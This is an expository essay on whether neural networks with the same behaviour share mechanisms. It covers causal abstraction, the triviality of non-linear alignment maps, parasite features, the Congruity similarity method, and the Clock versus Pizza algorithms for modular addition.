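Systems that behave alike under one set of conditions may behave differently under another, as the XOR networks do. In an experiment that Paclet and Duprat cite, two circuits controlling part of a crab's stomach behaved alike under normal conditions. One kind of disturbance made them behave differently, but another did not.

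### A loop and a chain

For some systems, no amount of behavioural testing of a given kind can reveal the mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026, preprint) gives an example built from two systems of four units each. Each unit is either on or off, and all four update together in steps.

One of the systems is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another. Each unit takes input from the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The units are noisy and follow this rule between 78% and 85% of the time. The other is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel in one direction. Its first unit is a coin flip, and each later unit correctly copies the one before it about 70% of the time.

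In both systems, the input is unit 1's starting state, and the researcher reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and from unit 3 in the chain. The chain copies the input twice. In the recurrent network, units 2, 3 and 4 each combine unit 1's starting state with those of two other units. When unit 1 combines these results at the second step, its own starting state enters three times and every other starting state enters twice. Because the units only register whether a count is odd, the pairs cancel and the input remains. He et al. set the noise so that the output matches the input about 57.8% of the time in both systems, whatever the starting states of the other units. The two systems are equivalent only at this two-step delay.

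To measure the difference in organization, He and colleagues use integrated information, a quantity from a disputed theory of consciousness. It measures roughly how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. The recurrent network scores 0.28 bits. The chain scores zero because nothing feeds into its first unit, so cutting that unit's inputs destroys nothing. He and colleagues also prove that any recurrent network of this general type has a feed-forward counterpart with the same behaviour after any chosen number of steps. They build it by giving each step its own layer of units.

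### When more trials don't help

He and colleagues use a quantity called information distance to work out whether an experiment can establish a claim about mechanism, such as "this system has integrated information above zero". For each rival mechanism that would make the claim false, one can calculate how strongly an average trial favours the true mechanism. The information distance, *D*, is this figure for the rival hardest to rule out, using the best available mix of experiments.

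If a researcher accepts an error rate of *α* and the distance is *D*, any procedure that is certain to eventually establish the claim needs at least ln(1/*α*)/*D* trials on average. For an error rate of 5% and a distance of 0.01, that is about 300 trials.

Suppose a researcher can only set the recurrent network's input and read its output after two steps. The chain would produce the same results, so the distance is zero and more trials would not help. A procedure with a 5% error rate would then assert the claim at most 5% of the time, even though it is true.

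Recording from inside the system can distinguish the recurrent network from the chain. With one interior unit recorded, about 17 trials are enough to favour the recurrent network by 20 to 1. With all four units recorded, about four trials are enough. Ruling out every possible system with no integrated information can take longer, since the chain is only one of them.

Partial recordings can leave similar gaps. If one unit in a network like this goes unrecorded, observations of a single step can be consistent with values of integrated information that differ by as much as 1.13 bits. More single-step recordings do not narrow this range, but recording later steps or setting the unrecorded unit directly can.

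### Counting units and heads

The loop and the chain are artificial, so He and colleagues also looked for differences among trained networks. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and report after each digit whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

The researchers then used interchange interventions to find which of the six hidden units in each network carried the running answer. After a network had read three digits, they replaced the activations of some hidden units with those from a different three-digit beginning. The network then read three more digits. The swap succeeded if the final answer was correct for the substituted beginning. The smallest set of units for which the swap succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

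For language models, the researchers used a task called indirect-object identification. For example, a prompt may mention that Mary and John visited a store and then end with "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers replaced the outputs of attention heads at the last token with those from a prompt that repeated the other name, and checked whether the model switched its answer. They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture, which had all learned the task to at least 98.9% accuracy.

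| Model | Success with best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed to exceed 90% | Heads needed to exceed 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

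The five numbered models share a training recipe and differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately, so something other than the seed may explain why it needs three heads where the others need two. Comparing the five with each other avoids this problem, but the result depends on the threshold. They all need two heads at 90%, but two of them need three at 95%. At the 95% threshold, one of the models went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, although its accuracy stayed above 97%.

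Larger models differ too. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family recall countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, the model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion each need three.

### Does a different size mean a different algorithm?

These results show that networks with the same accuracy can differ internally, but a different number of units or heads does not necessarily mean a different algorithm. Suppose a network stores the running answer in one unit, and an engineer replaces it with two identical units, each with half the original outgoing weight. A researcher would now have to swap two units instead of one to change the answer completely, even though every step of the computation would stay the same.

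Conversely, the two XOR networks use different algorithms, even though the smallest set of intermediate neurons that always transfers the answer has two members in each. Counting the parts that carry a variable cannot show how a network computes or later uses that variable.

The swaps in the 30 recurrent networks are evidence that every network has some set of units that carries whether the count of 1s so far is odd, and that the network combines this with the digits that follow. That fits a single simple algorithm, which keeps track of odd or even and switches whenever a 1 arrives. The networks may still update the answer in different ways, which this test would not detect.

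The language models may also be more alike than they first appear. In each of the five seed models, the successful pair consists of one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the pairs could have similar roles. GPT-2 small's three heads are all in layers 7 and 8. The experiment identifies heads whose outputs are enough to change the answer while the rest of the model keeps running. It does not show the whole mechanism, and in particular it does not show how the heads' outputs come to favour one name. To meet Polger and Shapiro's demand for a relevant difference, researchers would have to compare the steps of the computation in each model.

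### Three families of language models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) comes closer to this because it compares types of attention head instead of counting them. Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which come from different training pipelines. All three use about a billion parameters per token, though OLMoE has seven billion in total.

Xu sorted heads by which tokens they attend to. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. On the names task, name-mover heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct name, and S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name, supposedly to suppress it. Xu then ablated each group and measured how often the correct name was still the model's top prediction.

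| Measurement on the names task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the correct name to the repeated one | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Correct name is the top prediction | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Change in top predictions without previous-token heads (points) | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Change without name-mover heads (points) | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Change without S-inhibition heads (points) | −33 | −32 | +1 |

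Ablating a different group does the most damage in each model. But the models have the same function here only if the output is defined as the preference between the two names. If the output is defined as the top prediction, OLMoE does much worse, because it often ranks some other word above both names.

The choice of which output to measure also affects how different the mechanisms look. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads hardly changes its top predictions, but the average amount by which it scores the correct name above the other name falls from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore matter in all three models by at least one of these measures.

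Pythia, OLMoE and OLMo all succeed 99.6% of the time at completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing the five heads that attend most selectively to the starting year lowers the success rate by 69 percentage points in Pythia, about 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. These results are better evidence of multiple realization than those from a task about which person lives in which city, because the function is more nearly the same. Accuracy on the city task ranges from 49% to 91%, so differences between the mechanisms may simply reflect differences in ability.

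Xu concludes that it is a mistake to ask for "the circuit" behind a capability across model families, and that researchers should work out the circuit afresh for each model. This is close to Kim's idea of local reductions. The evidence for Xu's conclusion is limited, because Xu tested four tasks on a single trained copy of each model, so the differences between families could partly be differences between seeds. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name only 57% of the time, little better than guessing, whereas He and colleagues report 99.6% on prompts of much the same form, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

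Some types of head seem to recur across models. Xu cites work by Rhys Gould and colleagues, who found "successor heads" in GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and several other models. These heads typically attend to the current item in an ordered sequence, such as the days of the week, and raise the probability of the next one. When Xu searched for them in the three larger models, the leading candidates in OLMo and OLMoE attended mainly to the current item, as expected, but the leading candidate in Pythia 1B gave 91% of its attention to the previous token.

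## When two networks run the same algorithm

Whether Pythia 1B has a successor head depends on how closely a head must resemble those in GPT-2 small to count as the same kind. The same problem arises when comparing whole networks. Anyone who calls two mechanisms rivals, or says that one account covers both, assumes some standard for when two networks do the same thing in the same way. Two networks can meet one of several such standards and fail another.

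### From matching outputs to matching weights

The weakest standard for treating two networks as the same requires only that they give the same outputs on a set of test inputs. A stricter one requires the same outputs on every possible input. Networks run the same algorithm if they also go through the same intermediate steps. They have the same circuit if, in addition, their parts match one to one in both function and connections. The strictest standard requires identical weights, apart from the arbitrary order of neurons within each layer.

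| Standard | A pair that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|
| Same outputs on test data | The two XOR networks, which agree on the four inputs in the truth table but not on (0.6, 0.6) |
| Same outputs everywhere | An adding network that carries and one that looks up its answers, if the only possible inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Same algorithm | The first XOR network and a version in which two neurons, each with half the outgoing weight, replace *p* |
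| Same circuit | The first XOR network and a version with every weight and threshold doubled |
| Same weights up to relabelling | The first XOR network and a version that lists *q* before *p* |

These standards form a neat scale only once the set of inputs is fixed. Two networks can run the same algorithm on the test inputs and still give different outputs on other inputs, like the first XOR network and a copy with a lower threshold for *q*. Networks can also have the same wiring while their neurons do different jobs, as the two XOR networks show.

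As Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function. Strong equivalence also requires the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations. Richardson and colleagues consider this too strict a standard for comparing a brain with a computer. It is less demanding for two language models of the same type because they have the same basic operations available, so the open question is whether they use the same algorithm.

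The language model Centaur illustrates the difference between the two kinds of equivalence. Its developers trained it on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicts people's choices in new experiments better than models designed for those experiments. But Richardson and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which Centaur often continued to match people's choices after researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading. People rely on the instructions, so Centaur probably arrives at the same choices by a different process.

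### Two routes to the same result

To test for a shared algorithm, researchers need a precise account of what it takes for a network to run one. Most of them use causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the algorithm to match corresponding interventions on the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both as causal models, each with a set of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. The network is the low-level model, *L*, and the algorithm is the high-level model, *H*. An alignment map, *τ*, translates the state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map, *ω*, translates interventions. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* under consideration,

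*τ*(Run(*L* under *i*)) = Run(*H* under *ω*(*i*)).

A researcher can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If the network implements the algorithm, both procedures must give the same answer.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement is not enough to locate each variable in the network. Researchers usually address this by assigning each high-level variable its own group of neurons, with a rule for reading the variable's value from that group. Some neurons may belong to no variable. The result is called a constructive abstraction.

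The first XOR network is a simple example. The proposed algorithm has variables *P* = "A or B", *Q* = "A and B" and *Y* = "P and not Q". The map reads *P* from neuron *p*, *Q* from neuron *q* and *Y* from the output neuron. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and a researcher holds *q* at 0. Then *p* is 1, *p* − *q* exceeds 0.5, and the network outputs 1. In the algorithm, holding *Q* at 0 leaves *P* at 1, so *Y* is also 1.

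A researcher can leave each of the two neurons alone, hold it at 0 or hold it at 1, which makes nine possibilities for each of the four inputs. The researcher doesn't need to run all 36 cases, because the output depends only on *p* and *q*. It is 1 when *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, and 0 for the other three combinations, which matches the formula. No ordinary input produces one of those three, *p* = 0 and *q* = 1.

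The same algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of the second XOR network. *P* should be 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for the input (1, 1), but neurons *r* and *s* are both 0 for either input, so their values don't determine *P*. In this case, causal abstraction correctly implies that the two networks compute XOR differently.

### Variables that no neuron holds

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neuron. Suppose one neuron holds *P* + *Q* and another holds *P* − *Q*. Neither neuron holds *P*, but half of their sum equals *P*. In cases like this, researchers first translate the activations into new variables, without losing any information, and then look for the algorithm among those variables. Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction of the system under some such translation.

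Distributed alignment search is a common method for finding the translation. The researcher proposes an algorithm, and a training procedure adjusts the translation, while keeping the network's weights fixed, until swapping values of the new variables between inputs changes the network's outputs as the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures how often the predictions are correct for swaps not used in training. This score is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

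One test case comes from research on animals and infants. The network receives two pairs of objects and must classify whether the pairs are alike in being "same" or "different". Two circles and two squares are alike because both pairs are "same", and a circle with a square and a star with a triangle are alike because both pairs are "different". The obvious algorithm labels each pair "same" or "different" and then compares the labels. Researchers could not match this algorithm's variables to groups of neurons in a trained network, but they found the algorithm after rotating the activations. A rotation is a linear map, so each new variable is a weighted sum of neuron activations.

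### Why any algorithm can fit

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction, any network that performs a task counts as running any algorithm for that task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
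2. Every layer keeps all the inputs apart, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
3. For every possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

A small change to the second XOR network shows how the trick works. As it stands, the network violates the second assumption, because *r* and *s* are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding a neuron *t* with activation 2*a* + *b* and no outgoing connections leaves the outputs the same but makes the activations (*r*, *s*, *t*) different for each input.

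| Input (a, b) | Activations (r, s, t) | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose someone claims that this network computes *P* and *Q* after all. The map can list the values of *P* and *Q* that go with each of the four activation patterns, but it needs more entries to cover interventions. If a researcher holds *Q* at 0 on the input (1, 1), the formula predicts an output of 1, so the map needs a pattern that makes the network output 1. Any unused pattern with *r* = 1 will do, such as (1, 0, 7). Where the formula predicts 0, the map can use a pattern like (0, 0, 8). Four inputs and four combinations of *P* and *Q* give sixteen cases. The network produces four of them by itself, and the map fills in the other twelve with arbitrary choices.

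With this map, the network passes every interchange intervention for "(a or b) and not (a and b)". But nothing in the network computes "a or b". The person who built the map worked out the right answers and chose activations to match them.

The theorem therefore removes the difference between two of the standards in the first table. If any map is allowed, any two networks that give the same correct outputs run all the same algorithms. A functional account would then unify any set of mechanisms for a task, but only because the mechanisms would no longer count as different. The result is a causal version of Putnam and Searle's argument that every physical system computes every function. Philosophers had hoped to escape that argument by requiring the mapping to respect causes and counterfactuals, but Geiger and colleagues point out that the new result holds even though its mapping meets that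 requirement.

### What the maps can learn in practice

A map can be proven to exist even if no one can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: those that used single neurons, linear maps, and non-linear maps that were themselves small neural networks.

On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps had much more trouble in the third layer of the network than in earlier ones. A researcher might have concluded that the network makes its separate judgements about the pairs early on. With non-linear maps this pattern disappeared, and accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps even scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. (Guessing would give about 50%.)

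The results for language models were more extreme. The algorithm proposed for indirect-object identification had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names in the prompt followed the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Of the Pythia models in the study, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm with the smaller models, and they aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size.

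These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model cannot, so the map must have supplied the ability. None of the maps could align the two-pairs network with an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Accuracy stayed around 50%, although the theorem implies that a suitable map exists, and further experiments suggested that the non-linear maps were too small. The maps for the language models also did badly when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts, apparently because they had learned what to do with particular names.

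### Restricting the map

The obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This is more than a convenience, because later parts of the network can easily use a variable that is a weighted sum of activations, but may be unable to use one that takes a complicated procedure to extract. The Pythia results are also consistent with this restriction. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the largest non-linear maps scored almost perfectly from the start.

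But some networks seem to use non-linear codes. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence by giving each symbol a direction and recording its position in the size of the activation. They knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear, but admit that they cannot formally justify their preference for linear codes. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task.

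A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), gives further reason to doubt that linear maps are safe. It describes a hypothetical language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. One direction in the model's activation space controls the number of the verb. If we add a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but, like *t* above, has no outgoing connections, the subject's gender still has no effect on the verb.

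A linear map can make gender appear to control the verb, by defining a new variable along the line halfway between the number direction and the gender neuron's direction. Suppose the number direction has the value −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the gender neuron has the value −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. A researcher runs the model on "The man next to the counter" and swaps in the new variable's value from "The woman next to the counter". The gender values differ by 6, and the swap splits this difference equally between the two directions. Number therefore rises by 3, from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are", as if it followed a rule that women take plural verbs.

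An easy check in this example is to swap in the value from another sentence about one woman. The model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter", contrary to the rule. This check would not expose a false algorithm that gives the right outputs on ordinary inputs. The problem also arises outside thought experiments. The researchers report that distributed alignment search found parasite features in trained models on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

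Geiger, Harding and Icard look for the restriction in the purpose of an explanation. They consider a circuit for the two-pairs task that computes whether the first pair matches but separately computes the final answer directly from all four objects, so the judgement about the first pair has no effect on the output. With a suitable translation, the standard algorithm is still an abstraction of this circuit, but the interventions are odd. To change the judgement about the first pair, the researcher has to rewire the part that computes the answer so that it depends only on the second pair.

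Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the circuit does implement the algorithm, in a minimal sense, because the translation would let someone control the circuit in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. People usually want an explanation that helps them predict what the system will do in new situations. If a child judges pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the standard algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, then the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. There is no reason to expect the odd circuit to generalise in this way. They suggest that an algorithm will predict new behaviour only if the translation picks out variables that the system itself uses.

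Researchers can test this without first deciding whether networks use linear codes. They can fit the map on one kind of input and try it on another, as with the new names on which the non-linear maps failed. How different the new inputs have to be is still a matter of degree, and a map that works for new names may fail for longer sentences. So a claim that two networks run the same algorithm is incomplete unless researchers specify which maps they allowed and which inputs they tried.

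### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

These methods all need someone to propose an algorithm first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to establish that two networks share an algorithm without saying what it is. In their terms, an interpretation is a high-level algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and an implementation is any network that runs it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

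This is stricter than asking whether some network implements both. The first XOR network implements both "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "count the ones and check that the count is one". But another network could hold the count in a single neuron, with an output neuron that is 1 only when the count is 1. It would have no separate neurons for "a or b" and "a and b". If every variable needs its own neurons, this network implements only the counting version, so the two interpretations are not equivalent.

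How strict the definition is depends on which maps are allowed. If an interpretation describes every detail of a network and only one map is allowed, only that network implements it, and equivalence requires identical weights. If the interpretation specifies only the outputs and any map is allowed, every network with those outputs implements it. Sun and Toneva note that the triviality theorem extends this second result to more detailed interpretations.

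Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity. It takes two networks and makes a variant of each by changing components that do not matter for the task. It then checks whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can approximately turn each into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, neither should be closer to its own variant than to the other network.

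After *n* rounds, *s* is the number of comparisons, out of 2*n*, in which a network was at least as close to its own variant. The score is

Congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. The score is 0 if a network is closer to its own variant in all 200, and 1 if it is closer in exactly half.

### Sorting, counting and giving a drink to Mary

Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and two count, using the fact that a list of ten numbers that includes every number from 1 to 10 cannot contain a duplicate. They built a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) for each algorithm and generated 100 variants of each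 transformer, with different architectures and weights. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate.

Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. In 200 comparisons, a score of 0.43 would typically mean that a network was closer to its own variant about 157 times, and a score of 0.01 would mean about 199 times. So the procedure separated all six algorithms and also detected that the four sorting algorithms have something in common. It can't determine whether they are one algorithm or four. They count as one for someone who only wants to know whether a network sorts, but not for someone who wants to know whether it sorts in ascending or descending order.

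The second test used indirect-object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering components outside these circuits, then compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, but 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

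If this holds up, a researcher could study Pythia 160M and apply the findings to Pythia 2.8B, which is much harder to analyze. There were two exceptions. Pythia 160M had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia 410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that these models' name-mover heads may be subtly alike, but have no explanation.

The language-model test also relied on knowing the circuits, because the researchers used that knowledge to choose which components to alter. Congruity requires knowing which parts of the model matter, though it does not require a description of the algorithm. Variants made this way are also closely related to one model and are a small sample of all the networks that could run its algorithm, so two networks that run the same algorithm with very different activations might score low.

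Scores from different experiments are also hard to compare. Sun and Toneva measured the congruity between GPT-2 predicting the next token and GPT-2 identifying parts of speech, to see whether prediction sometimes relies on grammar. As they expected, the score was higher for tokens that end a sentence or close a bracket. But the score across all tokens was still 0.48, higher than the average score between two ways of sorting a list.

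### What similar activations guarantee

Sun and Toneva also prove that the similarity of activations limits how different two interpretations can be. They measure the difference between two interpretations, *d*(interp), by how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. The difference between the two networks' activations is *d*(repr). With the smaller error terms collected into *e* and *e*′, the results are

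*d*(interp) ≤ *d*(repr) + *κ*₁ + *κ*₂ + *e*

*d*(interp) ≥ (*d*(repr) − *e*′) / (*K* + 1).

Here *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ from one another, and *K* measures how much a small change in a circuit can change the activations. By the first formula, similar activations imply similar interpretations only if *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ are small. An interpretation as vague as "it computes XOR" has many widely varying implementations, so in that case similar activations guarantee very little. By the second formula, networks with very different activations cannot have nearly equivalent interpretations unless *K* or the errors are large.

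The proofs also assume that differences between implementations show up, at least approximately, in the activations being compared. That assumption is doubtful, since common measures of similarity ignore how a network divides the work among its neurons. Suppose one network has a neuron for the digit 1 and another for the digit 2, so the digits produce the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a second network, both neurons respond to both digits, and the activations are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second pair is a rotation of the first, so the distance between the two digits is the same in both networks, and a linear map turns one set of activations exactly into the other.

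Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks (*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, 2026). They trained small image classifiers to recognize handwritten digits, and gave some an extra objective that pushed each neuron to specialize in one digit. The networks with and without this objective were both about 98.5% accurate. They then compared the two kinds on several measures, using 20 random seeds for each.

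| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialized networks | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | 0.958 | 0.961 | No |
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | 0.976 | 0.976 | No |
| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 | No |
| Similarity in how neurons are organized | 0.958 | 0.502 | Yes |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% | Yes |

The first three measures are standard ways of comparing activations. RSA, for example, checks whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. None detected the change. A measure that compares how neurons respond across inputs did detect it, and the specialized networks also had more separate pathways for different digits.

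Bertram and colleagues did not test Congruity. It might do better because it compares each network with variants of itself, so even a small difference can count if it is consistent. But it also uses a linear measure of similarity, so it would miss a purely linear rearrangement like the one in the two-neuron example. Bertram and colleagues still recommend the standard measures for comparing what information a population of neurons carries, but they recommend using something else to compare how it is organized.

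It is less clear that the specialized networks run a different algorithm. Someone who allows rotations when looking for an algorithm has decided that it doesn't matter whether one neuron holds a variable or several share it. On that view, specialization alone changes the circuit but not the algorithm. But the two kinds of network also respond differently to blurred digits, which a rotation alone can't explain, because rotating one layer and adjusting the next layer's weights to match would not change any outputs.

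## Modular addition: two algorithms or one

Adding modulo *p* means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by *p*. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, because 13 leaves 1 when divided by 12. Researchers disagree about whether small networks trained on this task all run the same algorithm. Most of their experiments use *p* = 59. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 58, gives each of the 59 possible answers a score called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest logit. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one.

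The dispute began in 2023. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, and quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right. They analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it placed the numbers on circles and added angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then reported that very similar networks often compute the sum differently.

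### Adding angles

A transformer first turns each input into a list of numbers, its embedding. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, pairs of coordinates placed the number *a* at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and the whole number *k* is the frequency. If *k* is 1, the numbers from 0 to 58 go round the circle once, like the hours on a clock. If *k* is 2, each step is twice as long and the numbers go round twice. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies. A circle suits this task because *a* and *a* + *p* fall on the same point.

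Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm that Nanda's team described the Clock. To add *a* and *b*, it adds their angles to get *w*(*a* + *b*). The network stores coordinates and not angles, so it has to use the standard identities:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

These require multiplying a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*. Attention can do this, because it multiplies the information it moves by scores that depend on the inputs. The network then compares the resulting point with the point for each possible answer *c*, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The logit for *c* is

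cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other.

### Averaging points

Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight and so can't multiply them. This network still learned the task perfectly. According to Zhong and colleagues, it uses an algorithm they call the Pizza, which starts with the same circles but takes the point halfway between *a* and *b*:

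½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The part in the second pair of brackets depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums divide the disc into thin slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

The midpoint's direction gives only half the angle the network needs, and it may point the wrong way along the line, since the factor in front can be negative. Doubling the angle solves both problems, because two opposite directions have the same angle once it is doubled. The network can do this roughly with absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy for neurons that pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with 0, a rule called ReLU. The logit for *c* then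 becomes

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. If *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is almost at the centre, where the slices are too narrow to tell apart.

For example, the pairs (16, 15) and (30, 1) both sum to 31. With *p* = 59 and *k* = 1, 16 and 15 are neighbours on the circle, so the Pizza's extra factor is cos(π/59), or about 0.999. But 30 and 1 are nearly opposite, so the factor is cos(29π/59), or about 0.027. The correct answer still has the highest logit, but its lead is so small that a little noise could change the answer. Adding a second circle with *k* = 2 restores a large lead, because 30 and 1 are close together on that circle.

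| Pair | Pizza logit for 31, *k* = 1 | Pizza logit for 31, *k* = 2 | Pizza total | Clock total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 15) | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.993 | 2 |
| (30, 1) | 0.027 | 0.999 | 1.025 | 2 |

With both circles, the two algorithms answer 31 for both pairs, and they agree on all 3,481 pairs. They therefore compute the same input-output function if the output is the winning answer, but different functions if the output is the full set of logits. In the second case, someone could tell the ideal Clock from the ideal Pizza from the logits alone, so the two are not a case of multiple realization.

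### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Distance irrelevance, one of the measures that Zhong and colleagues introduced, relies on this difference. It uses only the logits for correct answers. They group the input pairs by *a* − *b*, average the standard deviations of the logits within each group, and divide by the overall standard deviation. In a Pizza, *a* − *b* largely determines the logit, so the result is close to 0. In their experience, Pizzas typically score below 0.4 and Clocks above.

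The other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects on a logit of slightly changing the embedding of *a* and the embedding of *b*. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. The Clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity is the average similarity between the two effects, and a value of 1 means that they always point in the same direction.

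Zhong and colleagues also edited the networks so that only some of the circles were left. They report these results for one network of each type:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for some values of *a* − *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts for pairs that are almost opposite on the circle. The other network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*. After this edit, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

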